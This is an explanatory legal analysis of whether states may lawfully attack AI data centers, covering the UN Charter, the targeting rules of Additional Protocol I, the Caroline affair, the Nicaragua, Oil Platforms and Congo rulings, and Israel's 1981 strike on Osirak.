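# The legality of attacking AI data centers under international law

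## The two bodies of law and the parts of an AI data center

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers on which companies and governments make and operate artificial intelligence models. No treaty specifically addresses whether one state may attack an AI data center on another state's territory, so the answer has to come from two older bodies of law, which lawyers apply separately. The law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*) governs whether a state may use force against another. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how states may use force once fighting has begun, including which objects they may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept.

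An attack must comply with both bodies of law, and complying with one does not excuse violating the other. If a state invades its neighbor without justification, its war is unlawful, but its aircraft can still lawfully destroy a column of the neighbor's tanks under the law of armed conflict. The neighbor is fighting a lawful war of self-defense, but it would still break the law if it bombed a block of flats in the invader's capital to frighten the residents. Under the preamble to the main treaty on targeting, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, nothing in the treaty can legitimize aggression, and its protections apply in full whatever the origin of the conflict. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of drone strikes in the Gulf in March 2026, the targeting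 rules bind aggressor and victim equally, and the US military's own manual takes the same position. The rules bind both sides because nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself. If the protection of civilians depended on which side was right, each would deny it to the other's civilians.

### When a state may use force

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, member states must refrain from threatening or using force against the "territorial integrity or political independence of any state" or "in any other ...". Firing a missile into a foreign data center is plainly a use of force, even if a private company owns the building, because the territory belongs to the state. The ban also covers threats, which matters for any deterrence policy based on threatened strikes.

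Lawyers accept three grounds for force in spite of this ban: self-defense, authorization by the UN Security Council, and consent.

Article 51 of the Charter preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". The word "collective" allows other states to help the victim. An armed attack is a grave use of force, so a minor border incident does not trigger the right. A state that acts in self-defense must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. The dispute over whether the right begins before an attack occurs goes back to the sinking of the steamer Caroline in 1837. Article 51 does not mention the future danger of a rival's technology, so a government that fears a foreign AI project has to show an armed attack, or at least argue that one is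 imminent.

The Security Council can authorize force even if no armed attack has occurred. Once it determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, Article 42 allows it to take action by air, sea or land forces if it considers that measures short of force would be inadequate or have proved so. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. These include the United States and China, home to most of the companies that build the largest AI models. In principle, the Council could authorize the destruction of a data center, but it is hard to imagine either country letting it approve a strike on its own soil. Regional organizations cannot act in its place, because Article 53 bars them from enforcement action without the Council's authorization.

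Consent can also make force lawful, although the Charter does not list it as a ground. A government may invite foreign forces to act on its territory, and force to which it has validly agreed is not force against it. For a data center, this most obviously covers the narrow case in which rebels seize the site and the government asks an ally to help retake or destroy it. It is much less clear whether a state can consent in advance by signing a treaty that provides for strikes on violators.

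### Which objects a state may hit, and at what cost

"Attack" and "armed attack" are separate legal terms. Article 49 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* defines "attacks" as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A bomb that a state drops in lawful self-defense is therefore an attack, and the targeting rules apply to it. An "armed attack" under Article 51 of the UN Charter is a grave use of force that gives the victim the right of self-defense.

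An attacker must first apply the rule of distinction. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Every object that is not a military objective is a civilian object. People often call a building with both military and civilian users a "dual-use object", but the phrase has no legal effect of its own. Nor do words like "critical" or "essential", according to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer from July 2026. Under this rule, a data center's importance to a national economy neither protects it nor makes it a target. The attacker must also judge each object individually. It cannot declare the enemy's technology sector, or one cloud company, to be a military objective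 and then attack all of its sites.

Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

A fighter aircraft contributes to military action by its nature, and a bridge on a supply route may contribute by its location. A commercially built data center would usually contribute through its use, meaning what it does now, or its purpose, meaning its intended future military use. The contribution may be indirect, as Just Security explains, but it may not be speculative. The advantage from the attack must also be military, so weakening the enemy's economy or pushing its government toward negotiations does not qualify. Because the test refers to the time of the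 attack, a building can become a military objective when an army moves its work there and become a civilian object again when the army leaves.

Attackers will often be unsure who is using a data center. In cases of doubt, Article 52(3) requires them to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. The article gives places of worship, houses and schools as examples. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in an online toolkit from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Tallinn, quotes statements in which France and Germany extend the presumption to computer systems. Germany applies it only if substantive doubts remain after a careful assessment.

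If the object passes the test, the attacker must then apply the rule of proportionality in attack. Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what was expected before the attack, not by what happened. A commander who had good reason to expect an empty building does not break the rule if a cleaner turns out to be inside. Launching an attack that is expected to cause excessive civilian deaths breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode. The expected harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as deaths in a hospital that loses power, but not mere inconvenience.

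Article 57 also requires precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. This step comes first in time, although it is last in the usual legal order. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm and, where several targets would yield a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off the attack if the facts turn out differently, and warn civilians beforehand unless circumstances do not permit it. Article 58 requires the defending government, to the maximum extent feasible, to avoid locating military objectives in or near densely populated areas and to protect the civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations.

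"Proportionality" also has a different meaning in the law on the use of force. Proportionality in self-defense, a customary rule that Article 51 of the Charter does not spell out, limits defensive force to what is needed to stop or repel the armed attack. Suppose state A shells state B's border posts for an afternoon and then withdraws its guns. Over the next month, B destroys every military data center in A, always when nobody is nearby. Each strike may satisfy proportionality in attack, but the campaign goes far beyond what was needed to end the shelling. Now suppose the shelling continues and a single data center directs it. Destroying that data center satisfies proportionality in self-defense. But if it also runs a city's ambulance dispatch, and B's planners expect the strike to cause hundreds of deaths and pause the shelling for an hour, the strike fails proportionality in attack.

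A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Additional Protocol I has 175 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Syria, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel and India did not sign. Iraq did not join until 2010. States outside the treaty are bound by customary international law, which consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. It applies whether or not a state has signed a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist mainly in the Protocol and in parallel in custom. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has called distinction a "cardinal principle" that binds every state, and the US military accepts the definition in Article 52(2) in its manual.

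However, custom does not match the Protocol exactly. Reprisals are otherwise unlawful attacks intended to force an enemy back into compliance with the law. Article 52(1) of the Protocol forbids them against civilian objects, but the United States disputes that custom contains the same ban. The two sources still agree closely enough on the questions that decide most cases about data centers that it seldom matters which one applies.

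### Inside an AI data center

In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, divide a data center into three parts: the buildings with their support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications.

The core of an AI data center is one or more halls of processors, mostly graphics processors or similar chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. A dense network connects the chips so that thousands can work on a single task. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which pumps, pipes and chillers must remove continuously. Power usually arrives over high-voltage lines at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and batteries and generators cover short outages. Some of the largest sites have their own gas turbines or stand beside a power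 station. An attacker could therefore stop the computing by disabling the substation or the cooling plant, without attacking the computers directly.

This layout matters legally because the attacker must judge each object separately. Just Security explains that when a facility consists of several distinct structures, only those in military use can be military objectives, and the rest stay civilian. On a campus of eight halls, military work in one hall does not make the other seven lawful targets. A substation needs its own assessment, and if it also supplies a town, the attacker must count the town's loss of power when assessing proportionality. It is harder to decide what counts as a separate object inside a single building. Most lawyers treat the whole structure as one object, but Alcala and Nasu hold that a data center is not a single object and that each component needs evaluation. Costa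 Rica goes further in a statement reproduced by CCDCOE, asking for an assessment of each separable computer, cable and router. An attacker can rarely single out such small components with a bomb, but can sometimes do so with a cyber operation.

Article 56 of the Protocol protects nuclear power stations. It also protects nearby military objectives, which could include a data center, if attacking them may release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The data center would lose this protection only if it gave regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it were the only feasible way to end that support. States outside the Protocol are bound only by a customary duty to take "particular care".

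A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, may be the most valuable thing in a data center. Whoever holds them can run the model on suitable hardware. They fit on a few storage drives, and engineers can copy them to another continent in hours, so a strike after the copying would destroy the machines but leave the model intact. If a cyber operation deletes the weights without causing physical damage, it is unclear whether the targeting rules on objects apply. Israel, Denmark and Chile hold that data is not an "object", as did most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of law in cyberspace. Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania extend the protection of civilian objects to civilian data. A physical strike mostly avoids this dispute, because servers and buildings are clearly objects.

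### Training, running and hosting

Data centers do three kinds of work that matter here, and one building may do all of them.

A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model. It uses a large number of processors that must work in sync. Because no customer is waiting for an answer, the site can be far from users. Engineers save the state of the model at intervals, so if a strike interrupts the run, they lose only the work since the last saved copy and can resume wherever they find enough comparable hardware. For the largest runs, such hardware may not be available for some time.

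Running a finished model, known as inference, means handling many small, separate user requests. Operators can divide this work among sites, and delay matters. Just Security points out that armed forces try to keep computing near where it is used, because the time data takes to travel limits what AI can do in fast operations. The analysis adds that a data center does not become a target just because it trained a model that was later deployed in a conflict, since the test depends on present or planned use.

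Ordinary cloud providers rent storage and computing to outside customers, including banks, shops, hospitals and ministries. A provider typically groups several sites into a region and keeps copies of a customer's data at more than one of them, so that the others can take over when one fails. It is very hard to tell from outside whose work is in which building. The copying also reduces both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage that an attacker has to weigh, since fewer civilians lose service when one site is destroyed and the enemy's forces lose less too. Far fewer outsiders depend from hour to hour on a site that only trains models, and the expected civilian harm from attacking it may be limited to the people who work there and whoever shares its power supply.

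### Peacetime, war and treaty enforcement

A state might attack another state's AI data centers in peacetime to stop an AI project before it succeeds. Such strikes are part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the thesis that states will deter rivals' bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The attacker would first need a legal basis under the Charter. The targeting rules would also apply without a declaration of war, because hostilities between two states are enough to start an international armed conflict. A first missile strike would therefore have to comply with both bodies of law.

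The question can also arise during an ongoing war, where most of the argument concerns the targeting rules. The law on the use of force still limits the scale of a defender's campaign, and it applies in full when the data center is in a third country. Iran's strikes on sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, during its war with the United States and Israel, raised this third-country issue.

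The remaining setting is treaty enforcement. Suppose states agree to limit the training of powerful models, and one of them appears to be breaking the limit in a guarded building. A treaty breach is not in itself an armed attack, so to use force the other parties would need a Security Council resolution or some form of consent that the accused state gave when it signed. Any strike would still have to follow the targeting rules.

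## The Caroline, 1837: when force may come before an attack

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether it may act sooner. Most begin with the British raid on the American steamboat Caroline in December 1837, because the two governments' letters about it contain the test that later writers quote most often.

### The raid and the letters

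In 1837 Britain was fighting a rebellion in Canada, then its colony. A group of rebels, most of them US citizens, had occupied Navy Island, on the British side of the Niagara River. The Caroline, a privately owned steamer, carried men and munitions to them from the New York shore. On the night of December 29, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the river to the boat's American dock, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Newspapers exaggerated the bloodshed. The raid probably killed one American, according to *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018).

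The first exchange of letters did not resolve the dispute. The US secretary of state demanded redress, and Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, replied that self-defense and self-preservation had made the raid necessary. The American minister in London objected that British forces had faced no imminent danger. He waited more than three years for an answer (Green, 2006, *Docking the Caroline*).

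The dispute revived in November 1840, when New York authorities arrested Alexander McLeod, a British subject from Canada, and charged him with murder and arson. He had boasted of taking part in the raid, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Alexander McLeod, 1841*. Britain protested that the raid was an official act, for which no individual could be held responsible in court. The New York courts rejected that argument, and the federal government believed it had no power to take over the case. A jury acquitted McLeod. Waxman thinks war with Britain might have been unstoppable if New York had convicted and executed him.

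Daniel Webster, the new secretary of state, set out his legal test in a letter to Fox in April 1841. He quoted it again in July 1842 to Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to Washington to settle the outstanding disputes. Ashburton replied the next day that the two governments agreed on the legal principles and that the raid met them as fully as any comparable case in history. Webster denied that the raid met them, but the two men did not pursue the disagreement. The Webster-Ashburton Treaty soon resolved most of the border issues.

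### Webster's formula

Webster wanted Britain to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that the raiders did "nothing unreasonable or excessive", because an act justified by necessity must stay within the limits of that necessity.

The formula requires that force be necessary to protect the state, that the need be immediate, that no milder measure be available, and that the force be proportionate to the need. For the raid on the Niagara, Webster said Britain had to prove that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough. For a data center, the milder measures might include demanding that the operator cut off a particular customer, or damaging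 a substation instead of the computer halls.

Modern lawyers distinguish imminence, which concerns how long before an attack a state may act, from immediacy, which concerns how long after an attack it may still respond. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, treats both as evidence of necessity. The closer the attack, the less likely it is that talks or sanctions could stop it in time. Nobody seriously disputes that necessity and proportionality still bind a state that defends itself.

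### What the raid can prove

The raid is a doubtful example of striking first, because by the time the militia crossed the river, the rebels had held British territory for weeks and had shelled the Canadian mainland and passing ships. The English lawyer Robert Phillimore relied on these facts when he defended the raid in 1842, in a passage that the Canadian law professor Forcese quotes in *The Merits of the Case*. Forcese describes the raid as an effort to weaken an attack already under way, and calls its later use as a model of anticipatory self-defense "astonishing". Waxman, who reviewed Forcese's book, agrees and admits that he had made the same mistake.

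The law was also different in 1837. There was no general ban on force, and governments used "self-defense", "self-preservation" and "necessity" more or less interchangeably. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, has twice classified the Caroline as a case of necessity rather than self-defense, partly because the United States had not itself attacked anyone.

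States also did not behave as if Webster had stated the law. Britain had bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 because Napoleon might use the Danish fleet, and the United States had sent troops into Spanish Florida in the 1810s. Green doubts that either government could have met Webster's test. In 1923, long after the letters, Italy bombed and occupied Corfu over the assassination of an Italian, and the international body that handled the dispute did not condemn Italy's actions. Occelli concludes in *"Sinking" the Caroline* that the affair created no real doctrine of imminence and that the standard is obsolete.

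Green accepts much of this history but thinks the right question is whether governments adopted the diplomats' formula after 1945. Two diplomats could not make law for the whole world in 1842, but later governments could adopt their words. He concludes that the formula is not itself current customary law, though it remains a useful tool for understanding that law. This seems right, and it limits how a government can use the case. The sinking of the Caroline is poor evidence that a state may strike before any attack. Webster's words have authority only so far as states have accepted them since the Charter, and they cannot override the Charter's ban on force.

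The facts are still relevant to data centers because the Caroline was private property in a country that was not at war. The British complained that American authorities were "either unable or unwilling" to stop the rebels' supporters. An armed group today could rent computers from a commercial provider in a third country, and its victim might make the same complaint about the host government. But a provider can close an account in minutes, so the victim would find it much harder than the British did to show that it had no alternative to force.

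### Four positions on timing

Suppose state B has threatened state A and is building a data center to direct its long-range missiles. Lawyers give four answers to the question of when A may bomb the data center.

On the narrowest view, A must wait until B's attack has begun, but it could act once B had launched its missiles, before they landed. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein used the term "interceptive self-defense" for a response to an attack that has started but has not yet caused damage. Supporters of this view rely on the word "occurs" in Article 51, but their best argument is that other governments can verify a launch, whereas a prediction of one comes from the state that wants to strike. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly declared that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it.

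Supporters of anticipatory self-defense would let A strike a little earlier, for example when B's crews are fueling the missiles and a launch is hours away. They point out that Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right, which they take to include the older customary right to meet an imminent attack. They also doubt that any government would agree to wait for a first strike that might destroy its means of defense. Britain and the United States hold this view. In 2004 the UN High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of senior figures appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, also accepted force against an imminent attack if no other means would stop the attack and the response was proportionate. The Non-Aligned Movement objected. Roscini reports that the question remains open. If the right exists, he would limit it to attacks that are unavoidable and so close that there is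 no time for alternatives.

Now suppose that B has decided to attack in the spring and will move its control system into a mountain next week, where A's bombs cannot reach it. The attack is months away, but A may be about to lose its last chance to prevent it. Under the last-window reading of imminence, A may strike now. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of armed conflict, argued for this in 2003, provided the attack was almost certain. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, published principles under which imminence depends on factors including the probability and likely scale of the attack, whether it is part of a continuing pattern, and whether the defender will have another opportunity to act effectively with less harm to others. The US government adopted these factors in its December 2016 report on the legal framework for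 military force, and the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, did so in a speech in January 2017.

Supporters of the last-window reading argue that counting the hours until an attack made sense when armies had to mass at a border, but makes less sense when an attack can come without visible preparation. However, Bethlehem wrote his principles to address armed groups such as al-Qaeda, which had already attacked and meant to attack again. Using them to justify a first strike on another state would extend them considerably. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Roscini cites, rejected the last-window test in June 2025, both as a description of the law and as a proposal for changing it.

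The last answer, preventive force, would let A bomb the construction site before B had decided to attack. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the US government argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to be adapted to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and that it might need to act even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. It called this "preemption", though most lawyers would call it prevention. The argument is strongest for threats so destructive that waiting too long just once could lead to the loss of a city.

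The High-level Panel took distant threats seriously but rejected preventive force by a state acting alone. It said a state with good evidence of such a threat should take the matter to the Security Council, because if one state may act alone on such fears, every state may. In the example, B could learn of A's plan to bomb its data center and claim the same right to strike A first. Roscini finds no basis for preventive force in the text of Article 51 or in the general practice of states.

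The last-window reading is easy to confuse with preventive force. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, proposes replacing imminence with necessity. He would allow force even without evidence of a coming strike if an adversary's weapons program is about to give it "strategic immunity", the point at which the consequences of attacking it would be too severe. Oakley calls this the logic of preventive self-defense. His version does not require an almost certain attack, as Schmitt's does, so the two can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a state may strike the same building.

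### What the International Court of Justice decided

The court has ruled on self-defense in three major cases without deciding whether a state may respond to an imminent attack.

The first arose from US operations against Nicaragua in the 1980s. The United States had mined Nicaraguan waters, attacked ports and oil installations, and armed the contras, a rebel force. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose own rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua. In 1986, the International Court of Justice rejected this claim because Nicaragua had not carried out an armed attack, and supplying weapons to rebels in another country did not amount to one. By that reasoning, a government that merely lets foreign rebels rent computing time on its territory is even further from carrying out an armed attack.

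The judges added that the US measures would have failed the test of necessity anyway, since they began months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. They also noted that the United States had never reported its actions to the Security Council, which cast doubt on its claim to believe it was acting in self-defense. El Salvador did not publicly call itself the victim of an armed attack until 1984, years after the US operations began. An ally that wants to bomb a data center in collective self-defense therefore needs the victim state to say it has suffered an armed attack and to ask for help.

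The requirement that an armed attack be grave also comes from this judgment. The United States does not accept this requirement. Roscini notes that under the US military manual, any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defense.

Oil Platforms (2003) concerned US attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The United States said it was responding to attacks on shipping, including a mine that had badly damaged one of its warships. The court required it to show that the platforms were legitimate military targets, and found the evidence insufficient. A state that bombs a data center in self-defense would face the same demand, so it may have to prove the site's military role under the law on the use of force as well as the targeting rules.

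The court also considered the wider US operation, in which American forces destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft. It did not regard this as a proportionate response to a mine that was laid by an unidentified party and killed nobody. The judges compared the size of the response with the size of the attack. Roscini, like most scholars, would compare the response with what was needed to stop the attack. A state that strikes first has to rely on the scholars' test, because the size of an attack that hasn't happened can only be forecast.

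In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim that it had intervened in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in self-defense. Uganda said it was responding to cross-border raids by rebels, but its high command had ordered the operation "to secure Uganda's legitimate security interests", which the judges found were "essentially preventative". Only one of the five stated aims, to neutralize rebel groups that the Congo and Sudan had been helping, responded to anything that had already happened. There was also no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the raids. The judges remarked that capturing airports and towns hundreds of kilometers from the border seemed neither necessary nor proportionate.

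The Nicaragua and Uganda cases both concerned attacks that had allegedly already occurred, so the court left open whether a state may use force in self-defense against an attack that is only imminent. The legal case for preventive force is much weaker. In 2005 the court added that Article 51 does not permit a state to use force to protect perceived security interests outside the article's strict limits, and that a worried state can go to the Security Council. A strike on a rival's future technology would be very difficult to justify under that reasoning.

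### A checklist for the last-window reading

A government that wanted to destroy a foreign data center before any attack would probably rely on the last-window reading, because it does not have to show that missiles are about to fly. It would have to answer yes to five questions:

1. Does the adversary have the capability to carry out an armed attack, or will it soon?
2. Does it intend to carry one out?
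3. Is there good evidence of both?
4. Has the state exhausted the alternatives to force?
5. Would later action come too late?

No court has adopted this list, and lawyers disagree about every item on it. A state that meets its conditions must still keep its force proportionate, report to the Security Council and obey the targeting rules.

Commentators disagree about how developed a capability must be before another state may use force against it. Oakley argues that building an arsenal with the potential to destroy another state "begins to satisfy" the requirement of an armed attack, if the builder also has the intent and ability to use it. The High-level Panel gave the acquisition of nuclear weapons-making capability, with allegedly hostile intent, as an example of a threat that was not imminent. Data centers are harder to assess because the same processors can serve a missile force or an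 online shop. Computing power alone does not injure anyone, so a state that attacks a data center has to identify the armed attack that the computers would make possible.

Intent can mean a decision to launch a particular attack or a general hostility that might lead to one. Schmitt's argument depends on something close to a decision. Oakley would infer the threat from a pattern, such as years of support for armed groups and attacks on military bases. Such a pattern may show that a government is dangerous without showing that it plans to use the AI system in the data center. Leaders also make threats they do not mean, sometimes to deter an attack.

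Webster placed the burden of proof on the state that had used force, and the International Court of Justice has rejected claims for lack of evidence. But the evidence is usually secret intelligence, which the state will not want to publish. Oakley demands "competent intelligence" and a thorough public explanation. Under the Bethlehem principles, a state need not know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law if it acts on intelligence that turns out to be wrong. On a strict reading of Article 51, a state that strikes when no attack was coming has broken the law, however careful it was. Some lawyers would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, at least in a split-second reaction. That excuse is harder to extend to a strike prepared over months, because the planners had time to check the intelligence.

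Green and Roscini both hold that a state does not have to try every peaceful alternative before using force. It can rule out an alternative that it could reasonably expect to fail. Roscini lists negotiation, economic sanctions, law enforcement and cyber defenses short of force. The disagreement is over how much failed diplomacy is enough. Oakley argues that repeated broken agreements can show that talks are impracticable, even if the last round ended just before the bombing. A critic could answer that a government that has already decided to strike will always describe the talks as hopeless.

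The hardest question is whether a state could still act later, because it may be able to defend itself even after it loses the chance to destroy a particular object. If B moves its control system into a mountain, A can no longer bomb it, but A may still be able to intercept the missiles, destroy their launchers or deter B from firing them. The window for self-defense closes only when those options are gone too. Oakley's test of strategic immunity would let A act earlier, when a strike on the system itself is about to become too difficult to be worthwhile. Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 raise this problem, and so would sabotage of an AI training run. Bombing is also hard to call necessary if it would not prevent the attack, which may be the case when engineers can copy the system to another site in a few hours.

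## Osirak, 1981, and al-Kibar, 2007: strikes on unfinished reactors

On June 7, 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel estimated that Iraq could not have nuclear weapons before 1985, so it was attacking the reactor for what it might produce years later. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. In September 2007, Israel destroyed another unfinished reactor, at al-Kibar in Syria. Most governments said nothing about that strike, and lawyers disagree about whether their silence has any legal weight.

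### The raid on Osirak

Osirak was the larger of two research reactors that France was building for Iraq at the Tuwaitha research center. Fourteen Israeli fighter jets took part in the raid, which lasted about two minutes and wrecked the $275 million reactor, as the international lawyer Tom Ruys recounts in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* (2018). Four people died, including a French technician, although Israel said it had chosen a Sunday to spare the foreign staff.

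Osirak was to run on uranium enriched to 93 percent, which is also suitable for nuclear weapons. About 12 kilograms had arrived in June 1980, but the reactor reportedly still held no fuel at the time of the strike. Since 1970, Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. It therefore had to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

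Inspectors had last visited Osirak in January 1981 and accounted for all the fuel. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council at its *2288th Meeting* (1981) that inspectors counted the fuel elements and would easily notice if Iraq removed any. He also explained that to make enough plutonium for a bomb, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor's core with a blanket of uranium, which an inspector would see.

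The project had already been sabotaged. In April 1979 an explosion in France destroyed the reactor's core before delivery, and in September 1980 two aircraft with Iranian markings unsuccessfully attacked the Iraqi site. Ruys reports suspicions that Israel was behind both.

### Israel's legal argument

Israel reported the raid to the Security Council the next day and claimed self-defense under Article 51. Its ambassador, Yehuda Blum, said Iraq had refused a less enriched fuel that would have been much harder to use in a bomb. Iraq was also stockpiling uranium, though it had no power reactors, and had bought equipment for separating plutonium. Blum cited three French scientists who believed that Iraq already had enough material for two bombs and that Osirak could make plutonium for another each year.

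Blum had little faith in the safeguards. Inspectors came at most three or four times a year, gave notice, and could look only at what Iraq had declared. In November 1980, during its war with Iran, Iraq had temporarily kept them out. These were reasonable criticisms, but other parts of Israel's evidence were poor. US congressional researchers found that Israel had taken several Iraqi statements out of context, and they could not find others that Israel had cited.

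On the law, Blum called it absurd to apply the Caroline standard to a state facing nuclear destruction. He quoted Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that the Charter should not force a state to let its assailant strike the first and perhaps fatal blow. In Blum's view, the scope of self-defense had grown along with the power of weapons. (Iraq objected that Israel had left out Waldock's requirement that the attack be imminent.)

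Israel also argued that it could not wait, because the reactor would soon start up and bombing it after that would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harm tens of thousands of people. Experts disagreed about how great the danger was. Even if Israel was right, the argument only shows that a state determined to bomb the reactor should do so before it starts up. The harm to Iraqi civilians is a matter for proportionality in attack. It does not show that Iraq was about to attack Israel, and the feared weapon was still about four years away.

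### What the Security Council decided

On June 19, after nine meetings on the raid, all fifteen members voted for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981). Its preamble quotes the Charter's ban on force and notes that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not. Seven clauses follow:

1. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and of international norms.
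2. It called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future.
3. It considered the attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards system.
4. It recognized the right of Iraq and all other states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.
5. It urged Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards.
6. It considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress for the destruction it has suffered", but set no sum and no procedure for claiming it.
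7. It asked the Secretary-General to keep it informed.

The second clause covers threats because Israel had announced a policy as well as carried out a raid. Ireland had told the UN Security Council that it was deeply worried by Israel's claim to a right to act similarly in future. A state that publicly threatened to bomb rival data centers would invite the same objection even before it attacked.

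The resolution imposed no sanctions and did not use the word "aggression". It also did not mention self-defense, so it leaves open whether the Council would have accepted a strike against an imminent attack.

In November the General Assembly went further in Resolution 36/27, which passed by 109 votes to 2 (Israel and the United States), with 34 abstentions. It condemned Israeli "aggression", called on all states to stop supplying Israel with arms, and asked the Council for enforcement action. The Assembly could only recommend these measures, and the Council did not impose any.

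### The reasons states gave

Every state that spoke in the UN debates condemned the raid, but they disagreed about the law. China, Mexico and Spain argued that Article 51 allows self-defense only after an armed attack has occurred. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), the Spanish representative said that a right of preventive action would make a state "judge, party and policeman" over another. China's representative warned that Israel's argument would allow Israel to bomb any factory it imagined was working against it.

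Britain, Sierra Leone and Niger asked instead whether an attack had been imminent. The British representative said there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence", borrowing Webster's words. Sierra Leone rejected the self-defence plea because no armed attack had taken place or was imminent. The three governments seem to have accepted that an imminent attack could justify force, although they did not have to decide the point.

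Uganda argued that there had been no armed attack, and that Israel's months of planning and rehearsal were inconsistent with Webster's test. The point about planning is weak, because a state may prepare in advance for an operation it will have to launch at short notice.

The United States gave the narrowest reason. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that "diplomatic means available to Israel had not been exhausted", and quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel might have sincerely believed it was acting defensively. Taken alone, her statement could mean that bombing would have been lawful once diplomacy had failed, but it is hard to read as an endorsement of preventive force because the United States also voted for a resolution that found a clear violation of the Charter.

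Ruys thinks weak evidence only partly explains why states condemned the raid, and the debates support him. Both the IAEA and France, which knew the reactor best, denied that Iraq was using it to make bombs. But Israel had also openly asked for a wider right of self-defense, and many states replied to that request directly. The European Community refused to read Article 51 as allowing a strike on an alleged weapons program. Sweden said the right would expand "almost limitlessly" to cover dangers that each state defined for itself. Ruys concludes that states categorically rejected preventive self-defense but were divided over self-defense against imminent attacks.

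### Later defenses of the raid

Most scholars also considered the raid unlawful. Neil Kaplan was one exception. He conceded in 1982 that no nuclear attack was imminent but argued that Israel could act because such an attack might have ended its existence. Ruys replies that developing a weapon is not the same as being about to use it, and that states usually acquire nuclear weapons to deter attacks. He also quotes William Taft, the US State Department's legal adviser, who defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq on other grounds but accepted that one state may not strike another because the other state "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it".

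Matt Nydell, writing soon after the raid, accepted that Israel credibly believed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, that Iraq was committed to Israel's destruction, and that Israel could not reasonably expect to stop the program peacefully. He still found the raid unlawful, because its aim was to keep Iraq from gaining "substantial political and military power in the future". On this view, better intelligence or another round of talks would not have made the raid lawful. A government that fears a rival's AI project would face the same problem if it could show only that the project would make the rival much stronger.

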